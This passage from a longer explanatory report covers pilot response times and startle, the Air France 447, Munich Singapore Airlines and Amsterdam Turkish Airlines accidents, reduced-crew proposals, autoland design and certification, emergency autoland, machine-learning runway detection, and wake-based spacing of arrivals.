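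The type of failure matters too. An abrupt failure is easy to notice but gives people no time to prepare. They may miss a gradual one, and an intermittent one is hard to diagnose because it keeps disappearing. Two unrelated faults very rarely occur at once, so operators seldom consider the possibility.

The National Research Council warned policymakers that planning for median response times can have very different implications from planning for the longest ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of all crews recover from a failure within 8 seconds, one in 20 needs more than 20 seconds, and the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If 12 seconds are available, the median crew has 4 seconds to spare, but nearly a quarter of crews run out of time.

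The panel therefore asked for studies of how people respond to improbable emergencies and how to apply simulator results to real operations. People in an experiment know that something may go wrong, so they probably react faster than a crew on an ordinary night flight. The panel also recommended that recovery not depend on skills likely to fade.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex triggered by a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they observe. The Dutch researcher Annemarie Landman and her colleagues explained in 2017 that the combination is dangerous because a surprised pilot has to replace a mistaken picture of the situation with a new one, and stress makes that harder.

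The startle reflex itself passes quickly. A 2014 review of laboratory experiments, by Rivera and colleagues, reported that startle disrupted simple movements for up to about three seconds and more complex ones for up to about ten, and that it impaired information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. Few of the people in those experiments were pilots dealing with an emergency, so the figures are only a rough guide to how long startle would affect a pilot in the cockpit.

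Simulator studies show that surprise greatly changes how trained pilots respond. In 2013, Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they regularly practised: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the emergencies came as they did in practice, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Airline training had taught them how to respond once they recognised an emergency, but had given them little practice in recognising one.

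Landman and her colleagues found a similar effect when 20 airline pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator. All had practised the recovery beforehand, but they had more trouble following the taught steps when the stall took them by surprise. In another experiment, Wayne Martin and colleagues set off a fire alarm and a loud bang as pilots neared the height at which they had to decide whether to land. About a third of the pilots performed poorly, some by starting the go-around late.

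Certification tests assume shorter and more uniform delays. Under FAA guidance, test pilots simulating an autopilot failure wait three seconds before correcting it in the climb, cruise or descent, and one second on the approach. The count begins when a pilot would recognise the failure, so it excludes the time needed to notice it. Boeing made a similar three-second assumption for MCAS, and the designers of TCAS assumed pilots would start to follow a first resolution advisory within five seconds.

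Such delays are reasonable for a failure that jolts the aircraft and has one obvious remedy. A fixed figure also lets regulators test every aircraft the same way. But it is little help in designing for an ambiguous failure, where pilots spend the time noticing and understanding the problem. The two Lion Air crews took about eight seconds just to make their first trim input, and a startled pilot may still be thinking poorly half a minute after the event.

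Training can narrow the spread somewhat. In a 2018 study, Landman and her colleagues trained two small groups of pilots on the same kinds of failure, one in a predictable order and the other with varied, unannounced scenarios. The second group did better in a later test that surprised them. Airlines cannot train pilots for every surprise, though, and the study does not show how long the benefit lasts.

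### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The times below come from the BEA, the French agency that investigated the crash.

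| Seconds | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 | Autopilot disconnects |
| 11 | Climbing | One co-pilot says they have lost the airspeed readings |
| 46 | About 37,500 | Stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 65 | About 38,000 | Aircraft reaches its highest point |
| 97 | About 35,000 | Captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 207 | Near 10,000 | Pilot flying says they are about to reach 10,000 feet |
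| 263 | Sea level | Impact |

The crew noticed the failure almost immediately and correctly named its first symptom. The pilot flying took the controls within seconds, but he raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and slowed until it stalled. The airspeed readings were valid again after about a minute, but he kept pulling back on the controls for most of the descent, which held the aircraft in the stall.

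The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and none of the pilots mentioned a stall. It then stopped because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings. It started again when the pilot briefly lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set off the warning.

For most of the first minute, the crew could have kept flying safely by holding a normal nose angle and thrust. For some time after that, a determined crew that understood the stall might still have recovered. That chance ended well before the impact, because recovery from such a deep stall would have taken many thousands of feet. The crew had minutes to act but did not regain control. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and kept control, so a typical crew could handle the failure.

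Extra seconds help only if pilots use them to work out what is wrong. There is no fixed upper limit on how long this takes, and a crew that never does it will run out of time at any altitude. The captain's return did not solve the problem either. He had missed the first minute and a half, and he came back to contradictory instruments and two colleagues who could not explain what had happened.

### The proposal to leave one pilot in the cockpit

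Manufacturers have proposed that airlines routinely leave one pilot alone in the cockpit during the cruise. In these extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but one would rest for part of the cruise. A more ambitious idea, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot aboard. European rules currently require two pilots on all airline jets.

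Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval of eMCO between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported their argument that it would ease the pilot shortage and let crews rest better on long flights. Pilots flying alone would have to meet higher standards of health and experience. Fortune (2022) reported that more than 40 countries had asked the UN's aviation body to help make single-pilot flights safe, and that airlines also hoped to cut costs.

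The manufacturers' best argument for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies the cruise while the other rests, is that cruise usually leaves plenty of time to take over. The autopilot would be on throughout, and the crew could not begin a rest period if the aircraft had a serious fault or bad weather lay ahead. The aircraft would follow collision-avoidance instructions and start an emergency descent automatically. Pilots already take short naps in their seats while a colleague flies, but European guidance limits these to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. An eMCO rest period would last two to two and a half hours.

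Pilots' unions oppose both ideas. The US union ALPA (2025) argues that nobody has the data to predict how tired a lone pilot would become, particularly between 2 and 6 a.m., and that a second pilot gives passengers a second layer of protection. The European Cockpit Association's *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations* says that automation is not yet mature enough for one pilot. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Safety Starts With 2* calls reduced crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation".

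Both sides have a financial interest, since manufacturers would sell the new cockpits and union members would lose jobs. Air France 447 does not settle the argument, because it shows both that cruise can turn into an emergency within a minute and that two pilots sitting side by side can both miss the cause.

### What the European study found

EASA commissioned a study of whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Dutch and German aerospace researchers reviewed earlier work, surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

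If the lone pilot falls ill, someone first has to notice. In a 1971 simulation that the researchers cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, averaging a minute and a half. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation as well as a second pilot can. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes or so, but they might then discover the problem nearly 15 minutes late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

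The resting pilot then has to wake up, and sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. People also judge their own recovery poorly. The delay may not matter if the autopilot can keep the aircraft safe for that long, but it matters a great deal if the lone pilot falls ill during another emergency or if the emergency itself disconnects the autopilot.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act effectively for only 15 to 30 seconds. To be safe, a sleeping pilot would have to wake, realise what had happened and put on an oxygen mask within 15 seconds. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible. The pilot at the controls would face the same limit alone.

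The simulator experiments produced mixed results. In an A320 simulator, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and had returned to the cockpit less than three minutes before the fire began. Crews found it hard to resume working as a team. Four-fifths of them reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

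The other experiment used an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes two scenarios: a passenger whose illness worsened and a double hydraulic failure. The pilot flying decided when to call the other back, and a researcher brought the resting pilot to the cockpit about two minutes later. The resting pilots waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar and knew that the flight would be interrupted. The trials therefore tested how well one pilot coped alone and how the crew came back together, but not how quickly a sleeping pilot could take over.

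Pilots who called for help early in the medical emergency had a lighter workload than those who waited. One pilot alone in the cockpit chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. The procedure barred returning pilots from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia. Most crews struggled to follow it, and several pilots thought it unrealistic, especially for a captain returning to an emergency. There were too few crews to estimate how often these problems would occur.

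A pilot flying alone while a colleague rests may also need the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits, about as long as a planned rest period. The lone pilot could not leave the seat until the colleague had recovered from sleep inertia, and might be unable to wait that long.

The study leaves open whether eMCO could be made safe enough. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so they could not test how well those systems would work. But the manufacturers are proposing to remove a safeguard, and it is reasonable to expect them to prove that the replacement is as good. The savings are also uncertain. The researchers expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' duty hours, and they saw no sign of that.

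### Where the proposals stand

In January 2025, EASA moved its target date for a decision on eMCO from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the study, EASA said new cockpit technology would first have to prove its safety benefit on ordinary two-pilot flights. It renamed its rulemaking task after "smart cockpits", and its *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists the task as on hold at the end of October 2025.

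The delay affects manufacturers' plans. Dubois reported in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that advanced projects such as Airbus' DragonFly might remain at the research stage for some years. In ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025), the union's president recalled earlier talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026 and said the push had stalled. A union representative quoted in AirlineGeeks' *ALPA Says Single-Pilot Efforts Not Finished* (2025) called the push "paused and not over".

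A smaller dispute in the United States concerns business jets. Starting in 1984, the FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for two. It began partly to collect data, after finding no evidence that flying those jets with one pilot would be less safe. In September 2026, the FAA said it would stop issuing the exemptions and would rescind the existing ones by separate action, citing safety concerns and widespread failure to comply with their conditions (*Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions*, 2026). A month later, the head of the FAA said that extra training and changes to the aircraft might justify a new route to single-pilot approval (Ryan, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, 2026).

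## Automatic landing and take-over close to the ground

In the last 200 feet of an automatic landing, a pilot who takes over has seconds to work out what is wrong, compared with perhaps minutes in the cruise, and fog may hide the runway. Airlines have still used autoland since the 1960s because its designers set out to make a take-over near the ground unnecessary.

### How an aircraft lands itself

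Most automatic landings follow the instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft to the runway with two radio beams. One beam, the localizer, gives left-right guidance. According to the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, antennas beyond the far end of the runway transmit this beam with two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz. A receiver on the centre line picks up both tones equally. To either side, one tone is stronger, and the autopilot steers until they match. The other beam, the glide slope, marks a descent path, usually at three degrees.

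Satellite guidance can replace the ILS beams. A ground station at a surveyed position measures the errors in the satellite signals and radios corrections to the aircraft, which calculates its own path to the runway. But the FAA's guidance on operating in poor visibility, *AC 120-118* (2018), still accepted only ILS for approaches on which crews descend to 100 feet before they have to see the runway.

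On a Boeing 777, three autopilot computers work in parallel. From about 1,500 feet down, the mode display shows LAND 3 if the system is fully redundant and LAND 2 if it has lost some redundancy. The glide slope cannot guide the aircraft all the way to the ground, so the system relies on radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a signal off the surface. At about 50 feet, the autopilot begins the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent, while the automatic throttle brings the engines to idle. After touchdown, the autopilot steers along the localizer with the rudder and nose wheel.

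An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute is about 17 seconds from the ground at 200 feet, 9 seconds at 100 feet and 4 seconds at 50 feet. The flare adds a little time because it slows the descent. A 777 that landed automatically at Munich in 2011 took 14 seconds to descend from 110 feet, about five seconds longer than it would have taken at a steady 700 feet per minute.

### Fail-passive and fail-operational

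Regulators approve two kinds of autoland for very poor visibility, which differ in what happens after a failure. The table gives the FAA's 2018 limits. Runway visual range measures how far a pilot can see along the runway.

| | Fail-passive | Fail-operational |
|---|---|---|
| After one failure | System may stop guiding, but without upsetting the flight path | Remaining parts complete the landing |
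| Governing height | Decision height, usually 50 feet or more | Alert height, 200 feet or less |
| What the pilots must see | Enough to check that the aircraft will touch down in the right place | Nothing, if the system also steers after touchdown |
| Lowest runway visual range at touchdown | 600 feet | 300 feet |

If a fail-passive system fails before touchdown, the crew must go around unless the pilot judges that continuing is safer. The FAA acknowledges that a visual range of 600 feet lets pilots check the aircraft's position but is not enough to land by eye alone.

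A fail-operational system needs backup components that are already running. It might have two autopilots, each with two channels that check each other, or three autopilots, so that two remain to compare if one fails. If one of the redundant components fails above the alert height, the crew must go around, because another failure could leave them without guidance. Below the alert height, the system can finish the landing and the crew may let it, but the FAA does not require them to continue. They can still go around if the aircraft is clearly heading for the wrong place.

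### Why regulators rely on redundancy

A pilot taking over at 100 feet has about nine seconds, barely longer than the Lion Air crews took to make their first trim input. Practice might make pilots faster, but they still couldn't see the runway in fog. A second channel that is already flying the approach can take over almost immediately.

A low alert height also limits how long the redundant equipment has to keep working. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two channels fails on average once in 1,000 hours. A given channel then has about a one in 210,000 chance of failing during the last 17 seconds. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in that time is about one in 44 billion.

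The calculation depends heavily on that independence. A single cause that disabled both channels on one landing in ten million would be more than 4,000 times as likely as two independent failures. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), part of the European rules for approving these systems, therefore calls for special precautions against redundant parts disconnecting together. The total loss of a fail-operational system below the alert height must be "extremely remote", a term regulators use for failures not expected in the life of any one aircraft.

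The standard for fail-passive systems is much looser. It allows up to one loss of automatic control below the decision height in every 1,000 approaches, with the pilots as the backup. Unlike the Air France 447 crew, they have their hands near the controls and have already agreed what to do if the autopilot disconnects. EASA requires that the manual go-around need no exceptional skill, alertness or strength, and manufacturers typically demonstrate it with about ten flights. Those flights can show that the manoeuvre is possible, but not how often a tired airline crew would start it too late.

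Some failures have causes outside the aircraft and can affect every channel at once. In December 2021, the FAA restricted automatic landings in places where new 5G transmitters might disturb radio altimeters, because a spare altimeter would have been exposed to the same interference.

### Singapore Airlines 327

On 3 November 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 with 162 people on board was landing automatically at Munich when a disturbed localizer signal led it off the runway. Visibility was 2 kilometres and the cloud base was 300 feet. The times below come from the BFU's analysis of the flight recorders.

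| Seconds | Height or position | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 feet | Localizer signal becomes irregular |
| 8 | 30 feet | Signal begins to lead the aircraft steadily to the left |
| 14 | Left main wheels touch down | Captain tries to start an automatic go-around |
| 16 | On the runway | Captain presses the right rudder pedal |
| 21 | Leaving the runway at 123 knots | First officer also presses the right pedal |
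| 24 | On the grass | Autopilot disengages |
| 26 | About 40 metres left of the centre line | Aircraft begins to turn back |
| 49 | On the grass to the right of the runway | Aircraft stops |

A smaller jet had taken off ahead of the 777 and was passing between it and the localizer antennas. All three of the 777's receivers picked up the same distorted signal, so comparing them did not reveal the distortion. The autopilot has a monitor that can ignore a disturbed beam and briefly hold the aircraft steady, but in this case the autopilot followed the beam. The disturbance was too short for the ground monitoring equipment to register.

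The crew noticed the problem at about 30 feet, when the aircraft banked to the left. Sounds on the cockpit recording suggest that the captain pressed the go-around buttons just as the left wheels touched the runway. That contact had switched the system to ground mode, which disabled the buttons. He could still have pushed the thrust levers forward by hand, but he judged a manual go-around more dangerous than staying on the ground.

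Neither pilot pressed the disconnect button. They pushed on the rudder pedals while the autopilot continued to steer left, much as the Nagoya crew had pushed against their autopilot. When the force on the pedals disconnected the autopilot, the rudder was fully to the right, and the aircraft swung around and crossed the runway. Nobody was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged, partly because the weather had been dry and the ground was firm.

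The crew had about six seconds from the first visible sign to touchdown, and another seven before the aircraft left the runway. That might have been enough to disconnect the autopilot and steer by hand, but they spent much of it waiting for a go-around that the system would no longer perform. A pilot who had practised that exact situation might have done better, and the airline afterwards added it to its simulator training. In the meantime, FlightGlobal reports, the same go-around logic disabled the same switches on an Emirates 777 that crashed at Dubai in August 2016 after touching down and then trying to go around.

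Airports can prevent this kind of interference by keeping other traffic away from the beams, but this slows departures. Germany required this protection only when the cloud base was down to about 200 feet or the runway visual range to 600 metres. The airline's manual recommended autoland in much better conditions, when cloud was at or below 500 feet or visibility was 2 kilometres or less. The crew followed the manual and so used autoland when nobody was protecting the beam. The manual did warn them about this and told them to guard the controls.

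The controller was also clearing a backlog of departures after a foggy morning and working close to the minimum spacing. Under the international guidance for low visibility, the smaller jet should have passed the antennas before the 777 reached 200 feet, but it passed them about half a minute too late. The crew had not told the controller that they planned an automatic landing, and the German air traffic service said he would have held the smaller jet if they had.

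The BFU thought that telling the controller about a planned autoland should become a worldwide standard. According to the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, controllers there respond by saying either that low-visibility procedures are in force or that the critical area around the ILS is not protected. The ATSB was investigating a case in which an Airbus A330 had taken off directly in front of the localizer antenna. A warning from the controller helps the crew prepare, but it does not prevent interference with the beam.

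### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 stalled and crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. Part of the autoflight system had gone into a landing mode, although the crew did not plan to land automatically. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traced the mode change to the left radio altimeter, which was reading minus 8 feet.

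The automatic throttle used the left altimeter unless the system had flagged it as faulty, and the system had not flagged this reading. As the crew began their descent from 2,000 feet, the throttle entered "retard flare", the mode that closes the thrust levers just before touchdown and normally starts below 27 feet. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which was working correctly. It kept following the glide slope and raised the nose as the aircraft slowed.

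The controller turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was above the glide slope, so the crew needed idle thrust to descend and slow down. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch board, found that the aircraft did what the crew expected for about 70 seconds. The mode display read "RETARD", as it also did in an ordinary descent mode.

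At about 750 feet, the speed fell below the target of 144 knots while the crew worked through the landing checklist. The stall warning came 24 seconds later, at 460 feet and about 107 knots. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward almost at once. The captain then took control, probably interrupting him, and the automatic throttle pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the automatic throttle three seconds after the warning, but nobody selected full thrust for another six seconds. The engines took almost four seconds to respond, and the aircraft hit the ground about two seconds after that.

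The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had carried out the recovery correctly as soon as the warning began. The crew could therefore still have taken over at 460 feet, but only if they had hardly hesitated. The actual take-over made matters worse because the more experienced pilot interrupted a correct response. The captain was not required to practise stall recovery in regular training and may not have done so for years.

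The board faulted the pilots for not watching the speed and for continuing below 1,000 feet with the checklist unfinished, although the airline's rules required a go-around. Dekker, the board's own adviser, saw no good evidence that they had rushed. He argued that they had to notice that the thrust levers had not moved forward again, and that people are bad at noticing when something fails to happen. Boeing's manuals and training also gave them no way to know that the automatic throttle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying.

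Both accounts can be true. The airspeed was displayed the whole time, and its indicator turned amber and flashed before the stall warning. But a design that relies on the crew to catch one bad reading depends on a kind of monitoring that Parasuraman and others had found to be weak. Dekker objected that the same single fault could still cause the same accident even if pilots were told to watch more closely.

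Boeing had considered that fault in 2004, after two incidents in which the mode started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in. By 2008 it had received 12 reports of the mode starting too early, a very low rate for such a large fleet. The Dutch investigators pointed out that dividing the number of reports by all flight hours understates a danger that exists only on the approach. Pilots also reported few of the altimeter errors. The crashed aircraft had 148 of them in its previous 1,143 flights.

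Comparing the two altimeters would have exposed the error, and in July 2009 Boeing told airlines about a coming software change that would make this comparison. With only two readings, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is right, so it has to leave the problem to the pilots. With a third altimeter, it could reject the faulty reading, as long as the other two were correct.

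### Landing with no pilot able to help

In 2019 Garmin, an American avionics maker, introduced Autoland, an emergency system that lands small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport based on distance, weather, fuel and runway length. It flies there using satellite guidance, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands and brakes to a stop. Anyone able to fly can cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button.

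An airline autoland has to be about as safe as a landing by a capable crew, but an emergency autoland system only has to be much safer than leaving the aircraft with nobody flying it. It can therefore be worth having with less redundancy than an airliner needs to land in fog.

Garmin's Autoland system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to the company (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes Garmin's confirmation that the system successfully landed an aircraft that day at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

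The twin-engined Beechcraft had lost cabin pressure. Its operator's chief executive, quoted by King Air Magazine, said the two pilots put on oxygen masks and the system engaged automatically when cabin pressure fell too low. The system then broadcast a message reporting "pilot incapacitation" and announcing a landing in 19 minutes. But both pilots were conscious, and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that they chose to leave the system on as a precaution.

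The landing shows that the whole sequence can work in an emergency, though two pilots were there to stop it if it had gone wrong. The false message also matters, because controllers clear other traffic for an aircraft that cannot follow instructions, and they could not tell from this broadcast that someone on board was able to follow them.

### Cameras and machine learning

Pilots already use infrared cameras to land. An enhanced flight vision system shows the camera's image on a transparent display in front of the pilot, where the runway lights often appear before the pilot can see them unaided. An FAA rule that took effect in 2017 sets the conditions for using these systems in place of natural vision. The pilot still has to interpret the image and decide whether to land.

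Newer systems interpret the camera's picture automatically. A neural network, a program trained on many example images, finds the runway's edges and corners, and software then uses the runway's known dimensions to calculate the aircraft's position relative to it. Such a system would have been useful at Munich, where the runway was in sight but the radio beam was wrong. It would be least useful in thick fog, which is when crews most need autoland.

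Airbus ran the best-known airliner trials, a two-year project with an A350 that finished in 2020. The project included more than 500 flights, about 450 of them to collect video. Six flights tested automatic taxiing, take-off and landing using image recognition, with five take-offs and landings on each. Airbus reported success, but about 30 landings are too few to measure rare failures. Even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as one in ten at the usual 95% confidence level. Airbus would need about 3,000 landings without a failure to show by testing alone that the rate was below one in 1,000, the limit for losing a fail-passive system.

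Most products now reaching small aircraft do less than this. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) found more than a dozen companies working on AI for aviation. Merlin's system is meant to act as a virtual safety pilot and later to fly by itself, and Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to spot hazards such as other aircraft. Siff describes the FAA as supportive. A tool that alerts a pilot to traffic is much easier to approve than one that flies the flare, because the pilot can ignore a false alarm.

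The FAA and EASA are both approaching AI in steps. The FAA's 2024 plan for assuring the safety of AI calls for starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience, and it treats models that stay fixed after training differently from those that keep learning in service. EASA worked with Daedalean to study how to check a neural network, using runway detection as the example. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, provided that training ends before the system enters service. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for turning such guidance into formal standards.

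A neural network cannot be checked line by line against its requirements, as conventional software can, because its behaviour comes from its training images, and nobody can list every runway, shadow and snowfall it will meet. Adding a second network trained on the same images helps less than adding a second altimeter, because both networks may misread the same runway. A camera is more useful as a check on the radio beam or the satellite position, because fog, a passing jet or a faulty altimeter is unlikely to cause the same error in all three.

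## Closer spacing of arrivals on one runway

An arriving aircraft, whether on autoland or flown by hand, needs an empty runway and air that is not too disturbed by the previous arrival. Both depend on the gap between the two aircraft. At a busy airport, that gap also determines how many aircraft can land in an hour.

The gap between two arrivals must meet the largest of three limits. The first is radar separation, usually three nautical miles, which can fall to 2.5 on final approach where conditions allow. The second is the time the aircraft in front needs to land, slow down and leave the runway. The third is wake turbulence, a pair of spinning columns of air that trail from an aircraft's wingtips. AviationPros' *Memphis RECAT Increases Capacity Significantly* notes that wake turbulence has made small aircraft roll or flip over without warning. Large aircraft leave stronger wakes and small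 ones are easier to roll, so the wake distance depends on the sizes of both aircraft.

The number of landings per hour is the ground speed in knots divided by the gap in nautical miles. The table uses an assumed approach airspeed of 140 knots for every aircraft, so a 30-knot headwind cuts the ground speed to 110 knots.

| Gap (nautical miles) | Seconds, no wind | Landings an hour, no wind | Seconds, 30-knot headwind | Landings an hour, 30-knot headwind |
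|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 64 | 56 | 82 | 44 |
| 3 | 77 | 47 | 98 | 37 |
| 5 | 129 | 28 | 164 | 22 |

Actual rates are lower because traffic includes large and small aircraft and controllers leave a margin. *World first 'Time Based Separation' goes live at Heathrow*, from NATS, the UK's main air traffic service, put Heathrow's normal rate at about 40 landings an hour, falling to as few as 32 on windy days.

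### When the gap starts to close

The gap between two arriving aircraft tends to shrink in the last few miles because the one in front slows down first. Suppose two aircraft fly three miles apart at 160 knots, and each slows down when it is four miles from the runway, the leader to 130 knots and the follower to 140. With no wind, the gap is about 2.3 miles when the leader crosses the threshold, the start of the landing runway.

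The gap closes slowly. Even an aircraft flying 30 knots faster than the one ahead takes two minutes to gain a mile, so a controller watching the radar usually has time to act. If the aircraft are still far enough from the runway, the controller can slow the follower or turn it away. In the last few miles, the follower is already near its landing speed, so a go-around may be the only remedy.

Under the Heathrow procedures described in *Validation of the Time Based Separation concept at London Heathrow Airport* (Morris, Peters and Choroba, 2013), the approach and tower controllers must restore a gap that becomes too small. The following crew must fly the assigned speeds, tell the controller if they cannot, and go around if the controller orders it or the runway will not be clear in time. *Statistical Model to Estimate the Benefit of Wake Turbulence Re-categorization* (Coleman, Knorr and Ramadani,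 2019) explains that on a visual approach in the United States, the crew may be responsible for the gap themselves and must then break off the approach if the gap looks too short.

The following aircraft can usually go around because the one in front is landing, which leaves the air above the runway free. It loses its place and rejoins the queue. A go-around is harder to manage if the aircraft in front also goes around, or if another has just taken off, because the controller then has to separate two aircraft climbing in the same direction.

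### New wake categories

The traditional international rules sort aircraft into heavy, medium and light by maximum take-off weight, and require extra distance behind the Airbus A380. The minimum distance between two categories has to protect the most vulnerable pair of aircraft in them, so many other pairs fly further apart than they need to. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, divided the categories more finely, taking into account both the wake an aircraft makes and how well it withstands one. *"RECAT-EU" European Wake Turbulence Categorisation and Separation Minima on Approach and Departure* (Rooseleer, 2024) gives the distances below. The last column converts the change into seconds at 140 knots.

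| Aircraft in front | Aircraft behind | Old distance (nautical miles) | New distance (nautical miles) | Change in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 767-300 | Airbus A340-600 | 4 | 2.5 | −39 |
| Boeing 767-300 | Airbus A320 | 5 | 3 | −51 |
| Airbus A340-600 | Airbus A320 | 5 | 4 | −26 |
| Airbus A340-600 | Embraer 145 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Airbus A340-600 | Saab 340 | 5 | 7 | +51 |
| Airbus A320 | Saab 340 | 3 (radar limit) | 5 | +51 |

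The Saab, a propeller aircraft with about 35 seats, used to be classed as medium, like the A320. It now gets more room because wake turbulence can roll it much more easily. The new scheme makes some pairs safer while bringing others closer together. EUROCONTROL supported the scheme with a risk assessment based on more than 100,000 wake measurements, and EASA accepted the safety case in 2014.

The capacity gain depends on the traffic. Rooseleer puts it at 5% or more at peak times. The FAA estimated a 15% increase at Memphis, the first US airport to use a similar scheme, according to AINonline's *New Wake Separation Standards Boost Capacity at Memphis* (2013). Memphis is a hub for FedEx, a cargo airline that flies many large aircraft. The FAA (2015) also reported large benefits at Atlanta and New York's Kennedy airport but much smaller ones at Houston and San Francisco.

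Coleman and colleagues, who worked at the FAA, studied the effect using the recorded movements of individual aircraft. Where the rules had shortened the required distance by a mile, the typical gap between arrivals fell by about 37 seconds. Only 4.4% of arriving pairs at Chicago O'Hare qualified for a shorter distance, but the benefit spread further at busy times because one earlier landing also let the aircraft queuing behind it land earlier. At Chicago Midway, which had more small aircraft, the new rules added a net total of less than 50 minutes over five months.

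Heathrow went further in December 2024 by setting distances for each pair of aircraft types (NATS, *Mind the gap*, 2024). NATS (2025) reported that between 6 and 10 a.m., the average landing rate rose from 39.3 an hour in January–May 2024 to 40.6 in the same months of 2025, and the average delay fell from 5.6 to 4.5 minutes. It acknowledged that other factors could have affected the results. NATS helped develop the spacing software and sells it to other airports.

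These changes give the following crew no new tasks, but they leave less margin for error. Pilots cannot see a wake, so they can do little to check whether the distance is enough. A crew who doubt it can ask for more room, and a crew who fly into a wake while still some distance from the runway can level the wings and go around.

### Separating aircraft by time

When arriving aircraft are kept a fixed distance apart, a headwind increases the time between landings, so fewer aircraft land per hour although they are in no more danger. In March 2015, Heathrow became the first airport to separate arrivals by time instead. Its planners converted the old wake distances into seconds at a ground speed of 160 knots, so four miles became 90 seconds and six miles became 135 seconds. In a 25-knot headwind, aircraft 90 seconds apart need only 3.5 miles between them.

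A computer collects wind measurements from the aircraft, calculates the distance for the controller and draws a marker on the radar screen behind each arrival. The controller guides the next aircraft into place behind the marker, with some extra room for the gap to shrink. The marker never shows less than the radar minimum. For pairs with no wake limit, Morris and colleagues proposed a gap of at least 60 seconds, so that the first aircraft could leave the runway and the second could receive its landing clearance.

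The safety case relies on wind to break up wakes and blow them away. Morris and colleagues analysed about 104,000 wake tracks recorded by a laser instrument near Heathrow's runways. A wake was less likely to remain in the following aircraft's path at the new spacing in moderate and strong winds than at the old spacing in light winds. Averaged over all winds, though, the new spacing raised the chance of a wake remaining by up to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the pair of aircraft. The old rules had given crews an unplanned safety margin on windy days, and the new rules reduced it so that more aircraft could land. The laser measured the strength and position of the wakes, which is not enough to determine how badly a wake would upset a particular aircraft.

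In simulator trials with ten approach controllers, the markers allowed two more landings an hour on average and almost halved the proportion of gaps that were too small. In a separate trial with twelve tower controllers, there was no significant difference in the number of go-arounds or in how often crews received their landing clearance in the last 15 seconds.

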